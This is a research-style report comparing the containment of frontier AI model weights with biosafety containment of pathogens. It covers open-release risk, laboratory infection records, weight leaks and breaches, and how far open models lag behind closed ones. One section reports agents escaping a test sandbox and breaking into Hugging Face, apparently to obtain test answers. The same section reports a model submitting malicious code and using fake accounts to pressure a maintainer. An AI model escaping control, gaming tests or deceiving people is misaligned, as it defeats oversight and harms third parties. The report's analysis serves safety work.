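He expects open release to become harmful on balance when models can either speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or copy themselves and keep running without human help. The biological risk would also rise sharply once models could significantly speed up research into new weapons. He set those thresholds in 2025, so anyone who cites his verdict in favour of release should first check whether current models have crossed them.

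### Preparing for escape

Advocates of resilience point out that open models trail closed ones by months. Locking up the best model therefore delays an attacker by months, unless every other capable developer does the same. A vaccine works just as well whichever model the attacker used, if any. These advocates would put money and political effort first into vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

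Much of that spending would be worthwhile even without AI. Fast-moving pandemics that killed tens of millions of people began in 1918 and 2019. Two in a little over a century works out to roughly a 2% chance each year, more than ten times the added risk that Greenblatt attributes to open models. Vaccines and detection also help against natural outbreaks, though DNA screening does not.

Tse and colleagues list four things that determine how dangerous a release is: the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which they use it, and society's resilience. By that reasoning, a model too dangerous to publish now might be acceptable after some years of investment in public health.

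Greenblatt thinks that much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk while AI is only helping amateurs, but not once AI helps with advanced weapons research. He expects the danger to disappear only with far better biodefence than anyone has today.

Amodei's doubts about biology also apply here. He concluded from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, that defence against a new agent takes years even in the best case. If defences are that slow, the delay from containment is valuable. On Greenblatt's figures, each month without such open models would save about 8,000 lives on average, and governments could use the month to prepare.

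Another advantage of containment is that a company can do it alone, whereas it can't vaccinate a country or make DNA suppliers check their customers. A developer that publishes a dangerous model and cites resilience as the safeguard is counting on governments to pay for the defences. Greenblatt suggests that such developers should at least leave virology out of the training data and publicly support better DNA screening.

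### Whether the comparison misleads

A different objection is to the comparison itself. The risk researcher David Manheim argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between biological and AI risk matter more than the similarities, and he discusses three of these differences.

AI could attack a much wider range of targets than pathogens can. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied on an enormous scale. AI could also do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts and politics, few of which were designed to withstand it.

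Mitigation is also more developed in biology than in AI. Existing health services can turn to fighting a pandemic, laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, and an international treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim considers the ways of reducing harm from AI poorly understood and almost entirely theoretical.

The last difference Manheim describes is in standards. Doctors and laboratories know which diseases they must report and to whom, and most biologists follow safety rules partly because the rules protect them. When he wrote, AI developers had no comparable rules and nobody to report incidents to. The European and Californian reporting duties have since begun to fill that gap.

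One reader objected that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood. Manheim replied that immunologists at least have reliable, though expensive, ways to find out whether something works, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, rejected the idea of weighing similarities against differences in general. He said there is no answer to whether he and Manheim are more alike than different, because they are nearly identical for a discussion of how the heart works but may have little in common for one about films. He argued that a difference between AI and pathogens likewise matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is using the comparison to make. Byrnes added that nobody can explain AI to a newcomer without comparing it to something.

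Manheim accepted that his title could have been softer. He considers it fair to say that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but he objects to sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. In his experience, people mostly use the comparison carelessly.

Byrnes's approach is more useful for deciding what to contain, because each use of the comparison can be judged separately. Manheim's argument about attack surface, for instance, is strong for AI in general but weak when someone uses a model to make a pathogen, because the target is still the human body. The comparison works well for protecting weights with walls and guards, but poorly for making a model's answers safe to release.

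### Degrees of openness

Developers have options between publishing everything and locking everything up. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model should become more open as its developer shows that this is safe. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models freely available. If a frontier model crossed an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could experiment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world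 without access to those models.

The proposal responds to an obvious inconsistency. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous because of its knowledge of weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues also doubt that licences can control what people do with published weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

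Verified downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Özcan and colleagues model them on biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which share sensitive records with approved researchers. But each approved researcher would hold a complete copy of the weights. If 200 institutions each had a 1% chance of leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. One leak could make the model available to everyone, whereas even the biggest leak from one database would not expose the others.

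Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay in one place, but users lose some of the benefits of open models. A hospital could not keep its records on its own computers, and Hugging Face would have had to send its attack log elsewhere. That loss seems acceptable for a biologist studying a dangerous model.

### What evidence could settle

Better evidence could resolve some of these disagreements, but others are about values and could persist even if everyone agreed on the facts.

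| Question | Fact or value | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does broad access help defenders more than attackers? | Fact, and the answer may differ between computing and biology | Tests before release, and records of real incidents |
| How many people would use a model to attempt a biological attack? | Fact | Police and intelligence records, though such rare events leave little data |
| How much does safety research need the largest open models? | Fact | A count of studies that used them and could not have used smaller ones |
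| How quickly could governments build better defences? | Fact | Timed exercises, and experience from real outbreaks |
| Must a developer show that a release is safe, or must critics show that it is dangerous? | Value | Public debate and legislation |
| Is it acceptable to risk deaths now in order to reduce a larger, less certain danger later? | Value | Public debate and legislation |
| How much risk is worth accepting to keep AI out of a few hands? | Value, once people agree on the size of the risk | Public debate and legislation |

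Amodei and the signatories of Nvidia's letter disagree about the burden of proof as well as the facts. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before any harm has occurred. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the harm is small and can be repaired, but it is a poor rule for pandemics.

Another question is who should decide whether to publish a model. Despite his estimate, Greenblatt thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it decided on its own to publish a model likely to be above his danger threshold. He would want an impartial body to decide, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly. American biologists already need outside permission to take much smaller risks, such as keeping Ebola virus in a laboratory.

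## How often laboratory and digital containment have failed

Researchers have been counting laboratory infections for more than a century and have found thousands. Developers have held valuable model weights for only a few years, and almost no thefts have been publicly reported. This is weak evidence that data centres are safer than laboratories, because a theft can go unnoticed.

### Infections and escapes from laboratories

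The most detailed recent count comes from Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched medical journals, biosafety databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German, and excluded exposures that did not cause infection. They found 94 reports covering 309 infected people, eight of whom died. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen accidentally escaped containment.

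Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors, a broad category that includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture dish. Needlesticks and spills caused about 7% each. But half the infections involved one common bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and a single outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of them. Procedural errors caused nearly all the *Salmonella* Typhimurium cases, but only about 41% of the remaining infections.

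The escapes varied far more in size than in cause. The table shows seven of the 16.

| Year | Place | Pathogen | What went wrong | Human cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Singapore | SARS virus | Procedural error | 1 |
| 2003 | Taiwan | SARS virus | Procedural error | 1 |
| 2004 | Beijing | SARS virus | Procedural error | 11 |
| 2007 | Pirbright, England | Foot-and-mouth disease virus | Contaminated water leaked from old drains | Not stated; it reached nearby farms |
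| 2014 | National Institutes of Health, US | Smallpox virus | Staff found forgotten vials in cold storage | 0 |
| 2015 | Dugway Proving Ground, US | Anthrax bacteria | The army shipped live samples after incomplete inactivation | 0 |
| 2019 | Lanzhou, China | *Brucella* bacteria | A vaccine plant used expired disinfectant | 10,528 |

Most of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list infected nobody. The Lanzhou leak infected more than 10,000 people and the others together infected about two dozen, so an average per escape would be meaningless. The Dugway shipments also show that inactivation can fail.

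A later systematic review, covering 2000 to 2024, found 712 human cases in 250 reports. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. Needlestick injuries and misuse of protective equipment were major risks in both. The total is more than double the number Blacksell and colleagues found. At the rate they found, about 14 infections a year, the three extra years would have added only 40 or 50 cases. The rest of the increase probably comes mostly from a wider search or different inclusion rules, although the COVID-19 pandemic may have added some cases. Another search would probably find more.

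Where the cases were recorded also suggests that many are missing. Blacksell and colleagues found 238 infections in the United States, 11 in China and five in all of Africa. American laboratories are unlikely to be that much more careless, so the difference must largely reflect how often accidents are written up. The Chatham House paper *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and calls the published figures a significant understatement.

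Surveys of laboratories find many more infections than published reports do. In 1951 two American researchers, Sulkin and Pike, surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Laboratory practice has improved a good deal since then, but some of the difference must come from the method, because a survey can pick up infections that nobody would bother to publish.

### How many happened at BSL-4

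Neither count gives a figure for maximum-containment laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues sorted their cases by the risk group of the organism, not the biosafety level of the laboratory. Three of the 309 infections, or 1%, involved organisms in risk group 4, the most dangerous. Apparently, one was with Ebola virus and two were with Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus.

A pathogen's risk group is only a rough guide to the biosafety level of the laboratory where an infection happened. The Ebola case was presumably the Russian scientist who died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle in a BSL-4 laboratory. The two Crimean-Congo infections were in Türkiye, and patients' blood containing that virus may be tested in a laboratory that isn't BSL-4. The Taiwanese researcher who caught SARS in 2003 was working in a BSL-4 laboratory, although the SARS virus is in risk group 3. So at least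 two of the 309 infections, less than 1%, arose at BSL-4.

Very few people do BSL-4 work, so its small share of infections doesn't show that it is safer hour for hour. If BSL-4 work made up 1% of all laboratory work, a 1% share of infections would mean that its workers were infected about as often as other laboratory workers. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that stricter rules for the most dangerous organisms may help partly by reducing the number of people who handle them.

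The only escape that involved a risk group 4 organism was the smallpox virus in the table, which staff discovered while moving laboratories. Somebody had left the vials outside BSL-4 containment and everyone had forgotten them, so no airlock or filter failed. A developer could make the same mistake with an old backup of a model.

### Leaks of model weights

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. No theft of a frontier model's complete weights appears to have come to light since.

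Weights have leaked, though. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

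Both developers had given copies of their weights to people outside the company, and in each case one of those copies leaked without anyone hacking the developer. These cases support the earlier worry about verified downloads, but they are weaker evidence about a developer that keeps all its weights on its own machines.

Both leaks were also easy to notice because somebody published the files. A spy who copied a model for a government would have strong reasons to hide the theft, so the known cases are mostly those in which the person responsible didn't care about secrecy.

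### The Fireworks breaches

The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since then is a pair of breaches at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two bulletins. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had reached secrets such as passwords and access keys in a limited number of customer accounts, but there was no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

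In its second bulletin, on 9 November, Fireworks said investigators had found that the first breach, in October, affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks also disclosed a second breach, which affected more customer data. An intruder had reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider on 24 October.

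The incomplete weights belonged to a small number of Fireworks' customers, as a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, also states. Fireworks has not named those customers. No public account suggests that the weights came from a leading closed model. Fireworks mainly serves open models, so many of its customers' private weights are probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download.

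"Incomplete" could mean that parts of the files were missing, in which case the intruder got very little of use. It could also mean that the files were complete copies of models whose training had not finished, and those models might run quite well. It is unclear from the public descriptions which meaning is right, or whether the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them.

Weights may not have been the target either. Fireworks linked the October breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's investigators have seen such groups run up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day. Stolen access is easier to sell than stolen weights because the buyer needs no hardware and the victim pays for the computing, so an ordinary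 criminal may never bother to steal a model's weights.

Victims of a breach can also be slow to learn what they have lost. Fireworks at first found no evidence of access to customers' models, then confirmed about a month later that their weights were affected. Notion, a Fireworks customer that makes workplace software, gives its own timeline in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. On 6 November it warned that they might have reached real customer data. On 8 November it confirmed which dataset was affected, and Notion found that the dataset included customers' conversations with its AI.

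Another customer, Uber, lost driver's licence data to an intruder who used Fireworks' valid credentials to enter a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. Alarms that look for unfamiliar users are little use against someone with valid credentials. According to David, Uber's alarms never went off, and Uber learned of the problem from Fireworks two days later.

### Why the records are hard to compare

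Laboratories and AI companies differ most in how they find out that containment has failed. Laboratory staff can recount their vials to see whether any are missing, although inventories are imperfect, as the forgotten smallpox vials show. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so a developer cannot detect it by taking inventory and has to notice the copying as it happens or find traces of it afterwards in its logs.

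Laboratory infections also tend to be noticed, because a worker who catches a serious disease usually falls ill within days or weeks, and doctors may then test for the organism and ask where the patient works. This fails for diseases that are already common outside the laboratory, since, as Blacksell and colleagues point out, a worker with COVID-19 or tuberculosis may have caught it elsewhere. Stolen weights produce no such signs. A thief can run them in private for years, and even if someone later used them to do harm, investigators might not be able to tell which model was involved.

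Reporting rules have gaps in both fields. The American duty to report lost select agents doesn't cover many other pathogens, and most countries have no such rule. For model weights, the European code is voluntary, and California requires a report only once a theft has killed or injured someone. In the Fireworks case, Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the intruder had read driver's licence data, but American law has no comparable general duty to tell the public about a customer's stolen weights.

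Nobody publishes the number of failed attempts either. A company that has repelled 1,000 serious attacks and one that has faced only two would both report no thefts, but the first company's record is good evidence of its security, while the second's mostly reflects luck or attackers' lack of interest.

The empty record proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If an average of 40 BSL-4 laboratories operated during the 22 years that Blacksell and colleagues covered, the total would be 880 laboratory-years. Two known infections would be one per 440 laboratory-years, though the true rate is presumably higher because some infections go unreported.

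Suppose that five AI developers have each held weights worth stealing for three years, or 15 company-years. If each company had a 5% chance of losing its weights in any year, about 22 times the rate of known BSL-4 infections, the chance of no theft over that period would be 0.95^15, or 46%. If only one theft in five became public, the chance of no publicly known theft would rise to 86%. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore compatible with security that is better than a BSL-4 laboratory's or much worse.

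Comparing all laboratory infections with only the complete thefts of frontier models makes laboratories look worse than they are. Most laboratory infections stop with the person infected, and four of the 16 escapes never left the building. The equivalent for weights would be an employee opening a file without permission, or a copy on the wrong internal server, and developers don't publish those events.

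### When the thing contained can act

Unlike a virus, which can escape through a torn glove but can't look for one, an AI model with access to a computer can search for weaknesses, try them in turn and change its approach when one fails. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that this happens in practice.

The first led to the break-in that Hugging Face investigated with an open Chinese model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked-down test environment inside the company, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

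OpenAI later said that its models had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. According to OpenAI, they only read data in two of these and did not use them in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were reportedly active on the internet for several days. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* (James, 2026) cites a report that the company was slow to inform Hugging Face, which had already detected the break-in and published an account of it. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the incident was "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after completing its review.

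The second incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

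Only the OpenAI incident was an escape in the usual sense. In the other, the AI Security Institute had given its model internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards, so the model misused access it already had. Nobody has reported that weights were stolen in either incident. A developer that still has the only copy of a model can shut the model down, whatever it has done on other people's computers.

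Even so, the OpenAI escape is a problem for designers of secure facilities, because the models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment by a route the company didn't know about. A facility for frontier weights has to withstand the model it holds as well as the human thieves that RAND's levels describe, and the model may be better at finding software flaws than most of the staff. The draft SL5 standard partly addresses this by confining experiments that AI models write.

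For biological risk, theft by people is still the more direct worry. The models in both incidents attacked computers, and neither incident involved pathogens. But if a model that was out of control could copy its own weights to an outside machine, containment would fail too, and the developer could no longer stop the model by switching off its own servers.

### Reporting that would settle the matter

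Developers could make the two records comparable by reporting every unauthorised copy of a covered model's weights to a government body, even if no one was hurt. They would also report serious failed attempts to copy weights and any model's escape from a test environment. Cloud providers and companies such as Fireworks would have to report too, since weights can also leak from their machines. The government body would publish yearly totals, with the causes, and keep confidential the technical details that could help thieves.

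Canada's Laboratory Incident Notification system collects reports of incidents involving pathogens, and an annual publication gives their causes, which often include a failure to follow procedures. Other countries would need comparable systems before anyone could calculate a reliable global rate of laboratory containment failures.

The totals would mean little without figures for exposure. For laboratories, these are the number of people working at each biosafety level and the hours they work. For AI, they are the number of sites that hold a copy of the weights and the number of people who can access them. With both sets of figures, a researcher could compare failures per site or per worker.

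Reporting can't reveal a theft that nobody noticed, so developers would also have to measure how often they detect thefts. An independent team could try to remove a dummy file of the same size as a real model, without warning the security staff, and repeat this many times in different ways. Several years without a reported theft would be fairly good evidence that the real weights had not been stolen if the staff caught 18 of 20 attempts, but very weak evidence if they caught only four.

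## Whether an escape can be reversed

Opponents of open release often say that weights cannot be recovered once they are out, which is very nearly true of published weights. But a stolen file that has reached only a few machines might still be recovered, and any escape matters less once people can legally download a similar model.

### Outbreaks that ended and one that didn't

Viruses also copy themselves, but health authorities have sometimes stopped them after an escape. After the worldwide SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing between September 2003 and April 2004. The workers in Singapore and Taiwan infected nobody else. In Beijing, the virus spread to a nurse who had treated one of the workers, and then to people close to her. The authorities isolated the patients and kept hundreds of their contacts under observation,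 and the outbreak ended. Blacksell and colleagues counted 11 cases.

SARS could be contained without preventing every infection, because an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If the average is 0.8, for example, the first case leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five cases including the first. SARS was a good candidate for this approach because patients became most infectious some days after they fell ill, which gave doctors time to find them.

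Doctors have much less time to trace contacts with influenza, because people pass it on within a few days, often before they know they have it. In 1977 an H1N1 strain that had disappeared from people two decades earlier turned up in China and the Soviet Union, and nobody could trace contacts fast enough to stop it from spreading worldwide within about a year. Influenza normally changes from year to year, but this virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been in a freezer since then. Researchers still dispute whether it got out through a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine, and a few have suggested a natural source. Its descendants circulated until 2009, when another H1N1 virus displaced them.

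Some pathogen escapes are therefore also irreversible. An escaped file, however, needs no minimum rate of spread to persist. A circulating virus must find a new host before the old one recovers or dies, whereas a file can sit on an unplugged drive for years, as the 1977 virus apparently sat in a freezer.

Copying a file also takes little time or equipment. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit home connection could download in a little over six hours and keep on a single drive. The copy would be exact, as would any further copies made from it.

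Isolating 99% of patients would end almost any outbreak, but deleting 99% of the copies of an escaped model would not reverse the escape, because the model can be copied again from any that survive. If 1,000 people have downloaded a model and a takedown campaign has a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, ten copies survive on average. The chance of deleting all 1,000 is about one in 23,000.

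If only ten copies existed, the same campaign would have about a 90% chance of deleting them all. Speed therefore matters after a theft. Police who seize a thief's computers on the first day might recover every copy, but the developer could never be sure they had, because a thief can't prove that no other copy exists.

### What happens after publication

After an open-weight release, users download the files from a central repository, usually Hugging Face. Some upload them again elsewhere, and others make derived models by compressing the weights to fit smaller machines, fine-tuning them for a new purpose or merging them with another model. Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A request to remove the original doesn't automatically apply to the models derived from it, many of which have different names and owners.

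In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and removed them within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the files, and they soon put copies back online. This was legal because the team had released the weights under a standard open-source licence that lets anyone redistribute them and can't be revoked. Meta had a stronger legal position after the LLaMA leak of 2023, since it had never given the public permission to share those files, but its takedown requests worked no better. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops and publishing models derived from it.

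Licences mostly deal with problems other than reversing an escape. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and some large products to display the model's name. TechInformed notes that these conditions don't apply to internal use, so they don't cover someone who runs the model at home for a criminal purpose. That person would presumably ignore the licence even if they did.

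Withdrawing a model still reduces its use somewhat, because most companies won't build on a model its publisher has disowned, and casual users may not bother to look for a copy elsewhere. But this does little to reduce the risk from dangerous models.

### What still slows people down

Anyone who has a copy of the weights still needs hardware to run them. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 at one byte per weight would need about 20 H200s just to hold the weights. Renting them at an assumed $4 per chip per hour would cost about $80 an hour.

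Using a model hosted by someone else is even cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the estimated cost of a long hacking test of 100 million tokens at $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed models. The cost of hardware also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research institute's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier's performance within a year.

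Hosting companies are a more useful checkpoint than licences. A host can screen questions and ban customers much as a closed developer can, and if all the large hosts did so, most people who use open models would face some filtering. Determined users could avoid it by renting chips and running the model themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for ordinary testing. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without going through Z.ai or any other host.

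Old models also fall out of use as hosts drop them and customers move to better ones, though someone with a biological purpose has less reason to switch if the old model is good enough. More importantly, if thieves published the best closed model tomorrow, the leak would be permanent, but open developers would probably have released something equally capable within a few months anyway. The harm an escape adds and the time a company gains by preventing one therefore both depend on how far open models are behind closed ones.

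### How far behind open models are

In the most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Epoch AI uses a more elaborate method, based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. This test is generous, because the open model passes if it scores higher in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

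CAISI has also assessed several Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4, which Digital Watch covered in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI has results for hacking alone. Barry's more recent analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also covers only hacking.

| Source | Open models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
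|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | General | 93 days; 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

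The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions that anyone can read. For example, in CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of fixing software, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 42% against 78% on a private test of translating programs from one language to another. The higher estimates of the lag are therefore probably more accurate for tasks a model hasn't practised.

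Epoch AI also measures the lag from one public release to another. Closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so Epoch AI warns that its figure may understate the real gap.

When leading models are improving fast, a model that is only slightly behind them in time can be much less capable. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps ever in hacking ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came out three months later and performed "significantly below" the most recent leading models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

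None of these figures is fixed. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so that gap narrowed. Epoch AI's general estimate moved slightly the other way, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. (Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short.)

The delay gained by withholding weights also depends on the developer. A closed developer at the frontier gains the full lag between closed and open models. An open developer that withholds a single model gains much less, because its rivals are close behind. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while GLM-5.1, published 13 days earlier, scored 149.9, well within the margin of error. If Moonshot had withheld K2.6, the capabilities available to the public would have been almost the same.

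### Whether the lag holds for biology

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* applies the general figure of about four months to biology. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. In SecureBio's own test of 52 models, even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, while the most cautious closed ones refused nearly all of them.

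The word "capable" has less support. AISI says its hacking results can't be extended to other abilities, and CAISI's biology tests checked only whether GLM-5.2 would answer, not whether its answers were right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. But many models now score above 90%, so the test can't distinguish between them, and it measures knowledge more than the judgement a laboratory worker needs.

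The best direct comparison is now old, dating from 2025, and covers only one model. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss to be dangerous, and it mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had released almost four months before gpt-oss. That result is consistent with a lag of at least that length.

Running the day-by-day comparison on SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index would be a fairly easy way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. The index covers nine developers and more than three years of models, and it is built by the same method as Epoch AI's index. The closed models would need their safeguards switched off, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and would make open models look closer than they are.

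For specialised biological models there is often no lag, because developers publish the weights immediately. When a developer has withheld them, the lag has been similar to that for language models. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, in May 2024, and an open-source competitor, Boltz-1, followed six months later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), NTI expects the gap between open and proprietary biological AI to widen because good data remains scarce. That seems plausible for a company with its own automated laboratories, because its rivals can copy a published model design but don't have its unpublished measurements.

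### What defenders can do in a few months

The only real trial so far of giving defenders a head start has been in hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, about five months later, the Anthropic team judged that an open model, GLM-5.3, was also strong at building complete attacks on its own.

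After a flaw is found, the fix still has to reach every affected machine. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. The value of a head start therefore depends on how many fixes reach people's machines before it ends, which the figure of 10,000 doesn't measure.

Biological defences are slower. The fastest vaccine ever developed took nearly 11 months from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome to the first authorisation, and its developers knew which virus they were fighting. Four to eight months is too short to develop a vaccine, but it might be long enough for DNA suppliers to test and update their order-screening software, for public laboratories to prepare diagnostic tests, or for governments to replace expired masks. Most of this work goes faster if it is planned and funded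 beforehand.

Biologists may also fail to notice when the head start begins. SecureBio notes that a model's hacking ability can be demonstrated immediately on a computer, whereas biological harm requires materials and laboratory work. It expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, with no threshold that everyone recognises. SecureBio also calls the early release of Mythos an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice. It wants independent evaluators to have standard tests and access to frontier models before a similar moment arrives in biology. Without such evaluation, an open model could catch up before anyone saw a need to prepare.

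### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that a four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives on average, and an eight-month delay about 67,000, even if defenders did nothing with the time. These figures are as uncertain as his estimate. A delay also keeps the weights from honest researchers during those months and, as NTI (2026) notes, governments may know less about what a model can do when few people can examine it.

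Better evidence on four points would make that comparison much firmer.

- **The biological lag.** Evaluators would use private tests and let a skilled team fine-tune the open models first, as an attacker might. AISI did no such tuning for its hacking tests and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models.
- **What defenders finish.** At the start of each restricted release, they would publish a list of the defences they meant to complete. When an open model caught up, an outside body would count how many were in place. If screening companies had finished two jobs out of 20, the delay would have achieved little beyond postponement.
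- **What researchers lose.** Companies that vet biologists for access could admit equally qualified applicants in random order, then compare the work of those who got in early with that of those who waited.
- **Whether misuse rises after an open release.** Hacking is common enough for investigators to compare attacks before and after a model such as GLM-5.3 appears. Biological attacks are too rare for this, so the estimate of harm avoided would still have to come from experiments on how much a model helps people do the work.

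## Whether outputs give away what the weights hold

A BSL-4 laboratory can do its job without releasing live pathogens, because its products are research papers, diagnostic tests and inactivated samples. The developer of a served model, however, sells customers text that draws on what the model has learned, so it cannot avoid releasing part of what the weights hold, even if nobody copies the file.

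Knowledge can leave an AI company in three ways even if nobody steals the weights. A user may get a hazardous answer, which classifiers and vetted access are meant to prevent. A competitor may collect millions of harmless answers and train its own model on them. A researcher may take a job elsewhere and bring an idea that makes models better. Filters that judge answers one at a time do little to stop a competitor from collecting them, and they don't affect what a researcher takes to a new job.

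### The campaigns against Claude

Developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, with the existing model as the teacher and the new one as the student. American developers' terms of service forbid customers from building rival models in this way.

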